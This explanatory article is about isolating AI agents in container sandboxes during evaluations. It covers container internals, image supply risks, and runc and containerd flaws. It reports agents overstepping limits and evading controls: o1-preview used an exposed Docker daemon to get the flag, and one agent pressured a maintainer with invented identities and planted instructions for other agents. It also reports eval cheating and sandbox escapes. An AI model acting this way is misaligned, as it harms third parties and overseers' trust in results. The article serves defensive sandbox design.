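# Container escape, poisoned images and kernel flaws in environments for testing AI agents

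## Containers, images and the kernel they share

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, over many steps. Developers and government institutes test what an agent can do by giving it a task and letting it run commands on a computer, usually inside a container. A container is a group of processes that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. Containers start quickly and need little memory, and testers can discard them after each attempt. The separation is incomplete, however, because all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. Each container also starts from an image, a packaged file system that someone else has often built.

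The host is the machine whose kernel runs the container, and it may be physical or virtual. The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run, usually one container or a few. A container escape happens when code inside a container gains access to host resources that the container should have blocked.

### One command, from the model to the kernel

Suppose an agent's next step is to list the files in a directory. The model produces only text, usually on a provider's servers, so it has to write a request for the shell tool to run a certain command. The test framework determines what happens next. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released as open source in May 2024, is a good example. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research both build on it.

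Inspect runs as an ordinary program outside the sandbox. It calls the model, receives the request and runs the shell tool's code, all in its own process. Work is passed to the sandbox only when the tool's code explicitly requests it. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* states that setting up a sandbox does not move the tools, the agent's control program or the scoring code into it. With the common container software Docker, Inspect passes the command to the Docker daemon, a background program on the host that creates and controls containers and normally holds root (full administrator) privileges. The daemon starts a shell inside the container, and the shell runs the listing program. To open the directory and read its entries, that program has to make requests to the kernel, known as system calls. The host's kernel carries them out, and Inspect returns the output to the model in its next prompt.

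With this arrangement, the container needs no key to the model and no copy of the scoring code. The agent can work normally even if the container has no network access, because the model's traffic never passes through it. An escape widens what the model's commands can reach, but it does not move the model itself. Other systems divide the work the same way. The runner in METR's Hawk platform calls the model from outside the sandboxes, and OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness, which runs the agent loop and calls the model, from the computer where commands run.

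The separation is incomplete. A custom tool that runs in Inspect's process is outside the container, and switching off the container's network does not block a web search tool. Output from the sandbox also comes back into Inspect, and UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, mentions that agents might use injection attacks to reach Inspect's Python code. If Inspect and Docker run on the same machine, as they do on a researcher's laptop, a command that escapes the container runs on the machine that also runs the program holding the credentials and scores.

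### What the kernel does for a container

A Linux container is a set of independent kernel features applied to the same processes, and each feature leaves some gaps. Linux has no single thing called a container. *Deep dive into container internals* shows this by searching the kernel's source code for the word and finding nothing relevant.

Namespaces limit what a process can see. In the definition of the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside seem to have a private copy of it. Linux has eight types, which cover:

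- process IDs
- mount points, which determine what file systems appear where
- network devices and ports
- user and group IDs
- the hostname
- channels for messages between processes
- two of the system's clocks
- the root directory of the control groups

An agent that lists the running processes in its container therefore sees a handful, while the host may be running hundreds. All containers share anything that has no namespace, including the calendar date and time and the kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys.

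The namespace for user IDs, which makes root inside the container an ordinary user outside it, matters most for containment. Docker leaves it off by default, so root inside the container is also root to the host's kernel, restricted only by the kernel's other controls.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic processes can use. These limits stop one runaway agent from freezing the host, but they don't keep one container from accessing another's data.

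Capabilities split root's power into separate permissions. A web server that has to listen on a low-numbered port can have only the permission it needs to do so. Docker drops all but a short list of capabilities, so root in an ordinary container cannot load new code into the kernel or mount a disk. Docker acknowledges that the default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, either on their own or in combination with a kernel vulnerability.

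Seccomp (secure computing mode) filters the system calls that a container can make. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default profile blocks around 44. The profile is an allowlist, so it blocks any call not on the list, including calls added to Linux later. Many of the blocked calls also need a capability that the container lacks, but the filter has stopped real attacks that the other layers would have let through. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose exploit depended on a system call that Docker's filter blocks. Docker has since added a rule against CVE-2026-31431, a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface, but it can add such a rule only after somebody has found the flaw. Docker calls the profile "moderately protective". A stricter profile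 would break ordinary programs, so this one leaves roughly 250 or more calls open. Those calls make up most of a container's attack surface, the code and interfaces that an attacker can reach and try to misuse.

The remaining feature is a set of rules, enforced by either AppArmor or SELinux, that determine which objects, mainly files, a process may access. The administrator writes the rules, and a confined process cannot relax them even if it runs as root. DevPath's *MAC and Seccomp* explains that which of the two systems applies to a container depends on the Linux distribution. Docker regards these rules as an extra safeguard that overlaps heavily with capabilities. Containers still run on a host where neither system is active, so anyone assessing a test environment has to check whether one is.

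### From image to running container

The files in the agent's directory listing came from an image. An image consists of layers, each an archive of files that adds to or changes the layers beneath it. A typical test image begins with a base image, such as Debian with Python, to which the tester adds the tools and files for the task. A short document called the manifest points to the layers and to a configuration file with settings such as the default command.

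The manifest refers to each part of the image by its digest, a cryptographic hash of the content. If one byte of a layer changes, the layer no longer matches the digest in the manifest. *Digging into the OCI Image Specification*, by the security firm Quarkslab, explains that the manifest's own digest identifies the whole image because the manifest contains the digests of everything else.

People usually specify an image by name and tag, such as "python:3.12-bookworm", rather than by digest. A registry, which is a server that stores images, then looks up the manifest that the tag points to at that moment. The publisher can point the tag to a new manifest at any time. This is how security updates reach users, but it also means that two runs of the same test a month apart may start from different files, with nothing in the test's configuration to show it. Inspect uses this Python tag when the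 tester supplies no configuration, and UK AISI advises testers who want to control the timing of updates to include the digest with the tag.

The steps for starting a container are standard across the industry. Under the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec*, software finds an image by name, downloads it, verifies it by hash and unpacks it into a bundle, a directory that holds the files and settings. A container runtime, usually the program runc, then reads the bundle, has the kernel create the namespaces, applies the limits and filters, and starts the first process. When a test needs several containers, such as an attacker's machine and a victim's, an orchestrator starts and connects them. Docker Compose does this on one machine and Kubernetes across a cluster.

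The hash check only establishes that the downloaded files are the ones the manifest lists, so a harmful file that the publisher put there will pass. Docker also counts image loading among the inputs an attacker could use against the daemon itself, before any container starts.

Test frameworks reuse images heavily. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* explains that Inspect pulls or builds images once for each sandbox configuration, then creates a new sandbox for every sample (Inspect's term for a single test item). Each new container starts without anything the previous agent left behind, but whatever the image contained is present again for every sample in the run.

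### Whose kernel answers

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. A container can look much like a VM from the inside, since both have a file system, a network address and a root user, but the host's kernel handles the container's system calls.

A VM runs its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the VM but must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Containers use the host's kernel, so exploiting the same flaw from a container gives the agent control of the host. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the guide to Hawk, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. Sandboxes on Hawk share machines, so that can include other people's tests. For work that needs more isolation than a plain container provides, Hawk also offers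 gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as a program on the host, and microVMs, which are VMs with very few simulated devices.

Product names don't reliably show how a sandbox isolates an agent. Inspect's "docker" sandbox is a plain container on the host's kernel, while Docker Sandboxes is a microVM with its own Docker daemon, according to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for Agentic AI*. Inspect's "local" option isolates nothing, and UK AISI reserves it for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. A test report that mentions only "a sandbox" therefore doesn't show what kind of isolation was used, if any.

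### Why an agent is not an ordinary intruder

Docker's guide concludes that containers are by default "quite secure", especially when the processes inside do not run as root. That seems fair for a web server, because an outsider first has to find a flaw in the server program that lets him run code. The container is a second line of defence that limits the damage if he succeeds.

An agent under test can already run code inside its container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes this access as "granted by design", and its benchmark of 18 escape tasks, SandboxEscapeBench, is built on that assumption. The agent has a shell inside the container, the standard command-line utilities, network access to the host and the internet, and in most tasks root, so the tasks test only whether it can get out. Docker's condition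 about non-root users is also less reassuring here. UK AISI tells testers not to rely on it against an adversarial model, because a capable one may obtain root in its container.

Server administrators also know what their program is supposed to do, so they can strip the container down to what it needs and treat anything else as suspicious. Testers have less to go on. According to UK AISI, it is hard to predict which tools an agent may need, how skilled it will be with them, and whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. If testers remove too much, the test measures the sandbox instead of the agent. The institute built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes could run Python safely but kept the agent from using the internet or the file system. Testers therefore give a possible adversary a working computer and plenty of time, which makes strong isolation far more important than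 it is for a web server.

### Where containment fails

The settings and the runtime form a layer between the daemon and the container. Docker will share any host directory with a container, even the entire file system, if whoever starts the container requests it, and an agent that can reach the daemon's control interface can make that request. Marchand and colleagues describe an early case from OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model. During a hacking exercise, o1 found a misconfigured Docker interface on the evaluation host and used it to start containers and read protected files. The configuration allowed everything the model did, so it needed no kernel flaw. Bugs in runc also belong to this layer, because the runtime handles host resources while it sets up a container. Twelve of the benchmark's 18 tasks involve this layer, eight in the container engine and runtime and four in orchestration.

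The other six concern the kernel and features close to it. A true kernel flaw can break containment even when the tester has configured everything correctly. The agent makes a system call that the filter permits, the kernel mishandles it, and the agent's code gains privileges that the namespaces and capabilities should have denied it.

The tester loads any harmful content in an image along with the image itself, before the agent runs its first command, so the content does not have to break into the container. It may then exploit a lax setting or a kernel flaw to reach the host. It can also do damage without leaving the container. For instance, it can alter a program whose output the scoring code relies on, so that the test gives a wrong result even though the host remains secure.

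A framework can catch only some of these problems. Inspect blocks containers from writing to host directories unless the tester overrides the block, but UK AISI warns that privileged containers, host devices and Docker's control socket can still give an agent access to the host. Inspect checks that the installed Docker version supports the features it needs, but it does not check for missing security updates. UK AISI leaves users to update Docker, Compose, runc and the host's operating system.

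## Deciding what a test environment must protect against

How much isolation a test needs depends on what the agent could damage and how hard it might try. Testers have to work out both before they choose a runtime or write network rules. At UK AISI, the senior person responsible for each evaluation and the technical lead agree on protections that fit that evaluation's risks.

### What an agent can harm

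The host is the most obvious thing at risk, along with every other run that uses it. An agent doesn't always need a kernel flaw to interfere with a later run. UK AISI, in its guidance on Inspect, describes a container that can write to a single host directory. If that directory holds the configuration file for the test's containers, the agent can rewrite the file to give the next sandbox more privileges than the tester intended. It can also plant a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, so that a later sandbox mounts host files nobody meant to share.

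Credentials and model weights matter because they can be used outside the test. An agent that finds a password, key or access token can use it wherever it is valid. Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are at risk mainly when the tester hosts the model, since a tester who calls a developer's model over the internet has no copy of them. A developer testing its own unreleased model may keep the weights on the same internal network as the sandboxes.

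An agent with internet access can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, when UK AISI was running agents on a cyber range, a simulated network in which they had to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The sandboxes were virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of one. The agents used the internet connection that the testers had given them. On the day UK AISI disclosed this, OpenAI disclosed a different accident. According to a summary by the software company Hexnode, a model in a misconfigured test exploited a real website that had the same name as the exercise's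 fictional target.

The test result needs protection too, since somebody may rely on it to decide whether to release a model. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Agents can also spoil each other's results. During the cyber range test, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so their runs no longer measured what an agent could do on its own.

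### Why an agent might press against its limits

The simplest reason for protection is that agents can cause damage by accident. In August 2025, UK AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took benign actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. An agent trying to free up disk space, for example, may delete files that belong to another run.

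Another reason is injected instructions, which are commands that a stranger hides in the files, web pages or program output an agent reads. An agent that follows them is working for the stranger, even though the tester gave it a harmless task. In UK AISI's July test, an agent itself planted such instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

An agent may also look for a shortcut when it cannot find a permitted way to finish its task. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. UK AISI thinks such tasks push models towards breaking the rules. But some agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed, so the mistake explains only part of what happened. The testers had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to, because they assumed that models with alignment training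 didn't need the warning.

Finally, an agent may attack the sandbox deliberately, sometimes because testers ask it to, as in SandboxEscapeBench. UK AISI is also researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes to pursue goals their developers never intended.

The reason an agent runs a harmful command affects which remedies help. Clear instructions and solvable tasks reduce accidents and shortcuts, and keeping untrusted text out of the sandbox reduces injection, but none of these measures stops an agent that is deliberately trying to escape. Isolation limits what a command can do, whatever the agent's reason for running it. As Rashidi points out, even a perfectly aligned model can do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the system refuses the command.

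### "It is only a test"

A command affects a kernel in the same way during a test as it does in a product, so the fact that the agent will be deployed elsewhere does not by itself make a plain container safe enough for testing. Harm requires something to damage, an agent that acts and a way for the action to succeed. To justify a plain container, the tester therefore needs to show that nothing valuable is inside it or reachable from it, that the agent will not try anything harmful, or that it cannot succeed.

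A tester can check a container for anything valuable by going through its files, settings, shared directories and keys, but it is easy to overlook things. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An inventory that covers only passwords and keys would miss this kind of information.

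Testers can also check what is reachable by reading the network rules and trying connections from inside, though some routes are easy to miss. Inspect's generated configuration gives the container no network. A custom configuration replaces it completely, and UK AISI warns that Docker's default then allows outbound internet access. Web search and code execution on a model provider's servers also bypass the sandbox's rules, so METR tells testers to treat enabling them as granting network access.

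With a plain container, "reachable" also has to include everything the host can reach, because an escape would put the agent on the host. The tester can run the container on a disposable virtual machine with no credentials, no other tests and no route to internal systems, so that an escape gains the agent very little. But the virtual machine is a second boundary, and the argument was that the tester wouldn't need one.

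Nobody can check in advance that an agent will not try to act outside the scope of its test. UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on its cyber ranges and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. These figures don't give a reliable rate for other tests, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what it had left behind. UK AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

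Good behaviour by one model is weak evidence that the next will behave well. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than the company's previous models. The institute's lesson from July is that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

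Testers can partly check whether an agent could escape by testing it against known weaknesses. UK AISI's early results from SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026, showed that advanced models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations when prompted to. Developers have released stronger models since, so those results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do. The public version of the benchmark contains only known classes of vulnerability, and even a model that failed every task might find a new flaw. Testers may be able to assume that a weak model cannot escape a carefully configured container, but they cannot rely on that assumption for a capable model.

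A plain container is justified only if an agent that escaped it would find nothing to take and no way to reach other systems. A tester can empty the sandbox, cut its connections and verify both. The justification can't depend on the model's future intentions or on the kernel having no undiscovered flaws, because nobody can verify either.

### How a test differs from deployment

In some ways a test is more dangerous than ordinary use. The model may be unreleased, so the tester has to choose a sandbox before knowing what the model can do. Testers may also switch off classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, to measure a model's full ability. UK AISI did this in the July test, and the models it used were not commercially available in that configuration. Testers also repeat very hard tasks many times, sometimes including tasks that a mistake has made impossible.

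But strict isolation also causes much less inconvenience in a test. A deployed assistant often needs its user's files, accounts and internet connection, so each restriction removes something the user wants. A test has no such user, and it can run on invented data with its software installed in advance. The tester can also destroy the sandbox afterwards.

METR's Hawk platform gives an idea of how much strict isolation limits the tasks that can run. Its "strict" level removes the containers' extra privileges, lets the sandbox reach only what the configuration for the whole set of tests allows, and uses a runtime that keeps the sandbox off the shared kernel. METR says that most tasks run unchanged at this level, but some do not. For example, a task that needs a graphics processor has to run in an ordinary container on the host's kernel, because none of the hardened runtimes gives a sandbox access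 to one.

The main drawback of restricting a test environment is that the test becomes less realistic. UK AISI allowed internet access in July because a capable human attacker would have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do in deployment. That is a reason to grant a particular connection when the test depends on it, but not to share a kernel with other people's work or leave unused credentials on the host.

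### The three axes of UK AISI's protocol

UK AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its toolkit to help testers choose a suitable level of isolation. The institute classifies isolation along three axes:

- tooling, which covers the tools a model may use and whether it can execute code
- host, which covers the measures that prevent a model from escaping or compromising the host
- network, which covers the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet

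Testers have to consider each axis separately, because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. In July, UK AISI's test environment was strong on the host axis, where it used virtual machines, but weak on the network axis, where it allowed open internet access. All the harmful activity used the network.

On the tooling axis, removing a tool works better than forbidding some of its uses. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Testers who provide a shell should assume the agent can run anything the container permits.

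The right settings vary with the task. An agent that has to find errors in a workbook of invented accounts, for example, may need only tools that read and change cells. Without a way to execute code, it cannot choose its own system calls, so the main risk to the host is a bug in the tools themselves. If the tester also provides Python, the agent can make any system call that the container's filter allows, and the host needs as much protection as it would if the agent had a shell. The task needs no network access or web search. The tester can copy the workbook into the sandbox instead of sharing a host directory, and keep the answers outside. A plain container is defensible here if the host is patched and holds nothing valuable, although a hardened runtime would probably add little overhead.

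In a coding benchmark, the agent typically repairs a bug in a real software project. It needs a shell, a compiler and the project's tests, so few tools can be removed. The project's files come from strangers and may contain injected instructions or harmful code. Rashidi cites CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that was fixed in version 2.0.65. Opening a malicious project could expose the user's Anthropic API key before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anyone who installs a complete coding agent in the sandbox should keep it updated and give it a short-lived key with a low spending limit.

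The benchmark also needs a hardened runtime or a microVM, because the agent runs unfamiliar code on every attempt. Testers can install the project's dependencies while building the image and then disconnect the network. If the agent has to download packages during the test, testers can allow only the named package servers. METR's rule that a task cannot grant itself internet access at the strict level prevents a stranger's benchmark from opening a connection unnoticed. Disconnecting the network also protects the result, because the correct fix for a public project is often public and the agent could look it up.

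In an exploit-writing test, the agent writes code that takes control of a vulnerable program. The agent needs a full set of tools, and every success is evidence that it can break software. The test should run in a virtual machine on hardware that no unrelated test shares. For high-risk evaluations, UK AISI's toolkit has a plugin for Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines. Testers should check that the target program still works in the virtual machine, since one of METR's microVM runtimes does not run 32-bit programs by default and restricts debuggers.

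An internal network connection between the attacking machine and the target is usually enough. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. A list of permitted sites would not always be enough, because an agent allowed to download tools from GitHub might also submit malicious code there. The rules therefore need to cover what the agent can send as well as where. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person review the agent's tool calls live and be able to end the run.

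### Bad settings or weak boundaries

People who build sandboxes disagree about what to conclude from escapes. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. SandboxEscapeBench partly supports this view, since the misconfigurations that models reliably exploited, such as privileged containers and exposed Docker control sockets, are mistakes a tester can correct.

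Others think an ordinary container is too weak a boundary for an agent, even with the right settings. NVIDIA recommends using virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Despite its large stake in containers, Docker chose microVMs for its coding-agent sandboxes, and its *Isolation layers* describes the separate kernel as the difference from containers. These companies also have products to sell, but their technical point is sound because correct settings do not repair a flawed kernel.

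Much of the disagreement is about what counts as configuration. The TechRadar column says that the OpenAI models escaped through a zero-day, a vulnerability with no available fix, in a proxy that was the sandbox's only approved exit. It still criticizes the design, using the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public system that scores each layer of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox). A proxy that an operator can reconfigure scores 2, while a sandbox with no network device scores 4. If choosing the proxy counts as a configuration mistake, almost any escape can be blamed on configuration.

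A more useful question is whether the environment would have held if every setting had been correct and every available patch installed. Correct settings would have prevented an escape through an exposed Docker socket, because they remove the socket. Neither settings nor available patches would have stopped an escape through a zero-day in a proxy or kernel, where only a different boundary or a second one could have helped.

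The public evidence doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs. TechRadar notes that OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the isolation mechanism, which makes the column's confidence about a better configuration hard to justify. The taxonomy gives kernel-enforced controls a 3 out of 4, even though a single kernel flaw can defeat several of them at once. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so nobody can say how many escapes a microVM prevents. None of the enforcement mechanisms in the survey addresses mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

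Testers should correct insecure settings first, because models already exploit them and the fixes usually take little work. For a capable agent, they also need a boundary that holds even if the host's kernel has a flaw. That boundary needs sensible network rules too, because the agents in UK AISI's July test reached real people even though the virtual machines held.

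## Removing escape routes in container settings and runtimes

Testers usually weaken a container's isolation for practical reasons. When a task has to start a second container, attach a debugger or save its results, the quickest way to get it working is often a setting that gives the container some of the host's powers. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, exposed Docker sockets and privileged containers easily arise in ad-hoc evaluation harnesses, developer tools and fast-moving agent prototypes. Models have become good at exploiting them, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has solved every public SandboxEscapeBench task at least once.

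### Settings that undo isolation

Privileged mode removes more protection than any other single setting. It gives the container all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, and it switches off the system-call filter and the AppArmor profile. A process can then mount the host's disk and read it. The namespaces stay in place, so the container still looks normal from the inside, with its own process list and hostname. Testers turn privileged mode on because a task runs Docker inside its container, or to clear a permission error from a single operation. For a permission error, the better fix is to find out which operation failed and grant only what it needs, such as a single device. A task that has to run Docker belongs in a virtual machine with its own daemon.

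The Docker control socket is a file through which programs send instructions to the Docker daemon. A test harness that runs in a container may need the socket to create sandboxes, and some tasks give the agent access to the socket for building images. The daemon will attach the host's whole file system to a new container on request, so Docker tells administrators to let only trusted users control the daemon. Sharing the socket file as read-only doesn't help, because a program can still send requests through it. It is safer to keep the socket outside the sandbox and have the test framework create all the containers before the agent starts.

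The daemon can also listen on a network port. iximiuz Labs' *Docker security introduction* warns that anyone who can reach port 2375, the insecure option, can run Docker commands and probably gain root on the host.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes the 2024 case in which a model used an exposed daemon. A version of o1-preview without its safety mitigations was supposed to exploit a program in another container, but a bug had stopped that container from starting. The model suspected a problem with name lookup, scanned the network and found that it could reach the Docker daemon on the virtual machine that hosted the test. It listed the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it used the daemon to start a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag (the secret text that proves a solution), then read the flag from the container's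 logs.

OpenAI's infrastructure did not rely on Docker's isolation or the virtual machine for security, and the company reported that the infrastructure stayed secure. OpenAI considered the model's behaviour benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, since the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. The test result was less well protected, and the model got the flag without solving the challenge. Blocking the daemon's port from the container network would have prevented this, as would checking that the target was running before the agent began. Testers still make such mistakes. According to OpenAI, the model that exploited a real website in 2026 had internet access because the testing company Irregular had misconfigured the environment, although the model had been told in its instructions that it had none.

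Testers share writable host directories with containers to supply task files or collect results without copying anything, but this removes the separation between the container's files and the host's. The danger depends on the directory. If it holds the host's system configuration, an agent may be able to add a scheduled job that the host then runs as root. Aleksa Sarai, a container engineer at SUSE who works on runc, found a developer tool at his company that shared the host's entire device directory with its container. Sarai (2025) points out in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that the tool only needed terminal devices, which a container can get through its own separate mount. For ordinary task files, the framework can instead copy the inputs into the sandbox and read the results out afterwards.

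Excess capabilities restore parts of root's power, and some are nearly as dangerous as privileged mode. The capability to load kernel modules, for example, lets a process run its own code in the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues also base a task on Shocker, a 2014 exploit that read host files from Docker 0.11 using a capability that bypasses file permissions. Testers often add capabilities for debuggers and network tools, but on current kernels a debugger can usually trace the same user's programs without any extra capability.

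Sharing the host's process namespace lets the agent see every process on the machine, including command lines that may contain passwords. If the agent also has enough privileges, it can stop those processes or reach the host's file system through the first process (PID 1). People enable this setting for monitoring and profiling tools, which can run on the host instead. If two containers in the same test need to see each other's processes, they can share a namespace with each other instead of with the host.

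On Kubernetes, an agent may be able to escape without any fault in its own container. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and by default it gives each pod a token for an account on the cluster. If that account is allowed to create pods, the agent can request a privileged one that mounts the host's root directory. The program that manages the tests needs this permission, and sandboxes that use the same account get it too. They should have a separate account with no permissions, and no token unless the task requires one.

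Careful teams also leave openings by accident. While Marchand and colleagues were developing SandboxEscapeBench, models escaped by routes the team had not intended, including default login credentials on the virtual machine hosting the container. The team disabled password login and replaced the default keys.

### Flaws in runc

A container runtime mounts the image's files, creates devices and writes kernel settings with the host's privileges before the container's isolation is complete. Some of the paths it uses are inside the image, so if a harmful image has a symbolic link where the runtime expects an ordinary file, the runtime may follow the link and act on its target instead. This can happen even if the tester has chosen every setting correctly. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes runc as the default runtime for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes, so a flaw in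 it affects a large share of container hosts.

In 2019 researchers disclosed CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that let a root process in a container overwrite the runc program on the host and run its own code there as root. Running a command in an existing container could trigger the attack, and this is how Inspect carries out an agent's tool calls under Docker. In January 2024 the runc maintainers fixed CVE-2024-21626, a flaw that left a handle to a host directory open while runc started containers. Code inside a container could use the handle to reach the host's files.

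The three flaws that Sarai disclosed in November 2025 all involve /proc, a directory through which the kernel displays information and accepts settings. Some files in it affect the whole machine. One determines which program the kernel runs after another program crashes, and that program runs outside any container with full host privileges. Runc normally prevents containers from writing to such files, and each of the flaws defeats that protection:

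- CVE-2025-31133 concerns masking, in which runc covers a sensitive file with the container's null device, an empty file. If an attacker has replaced the null device with a symbolic link, runc mounts the link's target instead and makes it writable. GCVE's *GHSA-9493-H29P-RFM2* (2025) explains that masking mainly protects hosts whose containers do not use user namespaces.
- CVE-2025-52565 gives the attacker the same access through the container's console device.
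- CVE-2025-52881 misdirects data that runc itself writes. An attacker can send the container's AppArmor or SELinux label to a file where it has no effect, so the container runs without its profile. In a stronger version, the misdirected data changes a setting for the whole machine.

Sarai worked out which common protections would have stopped each flaw on an unpatched host. Rootless mode, in which the runtime has no root privileges, also provides the protection of a user namespace because it always uses one.

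| Protection | Masking flaw (31133) | Console flaw (52565) | Misdirected writes (52881) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-root user in the container | Stops it | Stops it | Not a listed remedy |
| User namespace | Stops it | Stops it | Not a listed remedy |
| Rootless mode | Stops it | Stops it | Stops most of the writes |
| Docker's default AppArmor profile | Stops it if used alone | Does not help | Does not stop the full attack |
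| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Should stop it if used alone | Does not stop the full attack |

Two of the flaws would be blocked by AppArmor or SELinux if used alone. But an attacker can first use the third flaw to misdirect the label, which removes that protection. Testers would therefore have been wrong to count the access profile and the runtime's masking as independent layers.

An attacker can exploit these flaws only by influencing how a container starts. Sarai considers a host safe from them if it never runs images from unverified sources, but he warns that a Dockerfile, the instructions for building an image, is enough for an attack. An agent with only a shell in a running container therefore probably could not exploit them, but one that can build images or start containers could. A benchmark from an unverified source could also carry the attack in its image.

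The fixes are in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Sarai calculated a severity score of 7.3 out of 10 from runc's point of view, and expects a much higher score for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, do not treat such escapes as security issues, because they regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure.

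Updates can disrupt tests too. An early version of the runc patches made some file operations fail on busy machines, at a rate of about 3% in Sarai's harshest trials. The public release fixed this. Ubuntu's update then caused other faults, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) fixed on 24 November. Testers should run a few known samples after an update, since a broken container can look like a failed attempt by the model.

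Another runc flaw, CVE-2026-41579, became public in 2026 and is much less serious. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-41579*, a harmful image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a few fixed symbolic links on the host. Docker is not exploitable, because it places a read-only layer over the relevant part of the image, which Podman and containerd do not do. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at only 3.3. Runc 1.3.6 and 1.4.3 contain the fix.

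### The 2026 containerd flaws

Containerd is the program that manages images and calls runc for Docker and Kubernetes. On 18 June, Karp (2026) announced fixes for five flaws, three of them critical, in the containerd project's *Patch releases*. Four are in the component that Kubernetes uses to control containerd. The fifth lets a harmful image exhaust containerd's memory, which can also disrupt Docker.

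CVE-2026-53488 is probably the most worrying flaw for a tester who runs other people's images. Containerd copied labels, which are short text notes in an image, to the container without checking them. If the host had a plugin that acted on those labels, the image could cause a command to run on the host, even if the tester had not enabled any dangerous setting for the container.

Three others involve checkpoints, which are saved states from which containerd can restore a container. CVE-2026-53492 let an attacker who could create pods use a malicious checkpoint to add host devices and directories to a container. Kubernetes checks the pod's specification, but containerd took these additions from the checkpoint, so they bypassed the usual controls on devices. The attack works only on hosts where a feature for describing devices is switched on and a matching device description exists. CVE-2026-53489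 exposed host files through the container's log, and CVE-2026-50195 let an attacker substitute an image in the host's local store, where other pods might then use it. Sandboxes that cannot create pods are much less exposed to these flaws, which is another reason to remove that permission.

Karp credits Anthropic's researchers, working with Claude, and Google's Kubernetes security team, using Gemini, among the independent discoverers of three of the five flaws. These were teams of experts with AI tools, so this doesn't show that an agent could find such a flaw alone during a test. But it does suggest that testers of the same kinds of model shouldn't assume that only publicly known runtime flaws matter.

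All five fixes are in containerd 2.3.2, 2.2.5 and 2.1.9. The older 2.0.10 and 1.7.33 releases contain the fixes for the label and memory flaws. Testers who get containerd from a Linux distribution may receive the fixes later. For example, Debian's *CVE-2026-53488* still listed the packages in the bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable after the containerd project released its fix for the label flaw.

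### Hosts with graphics processors

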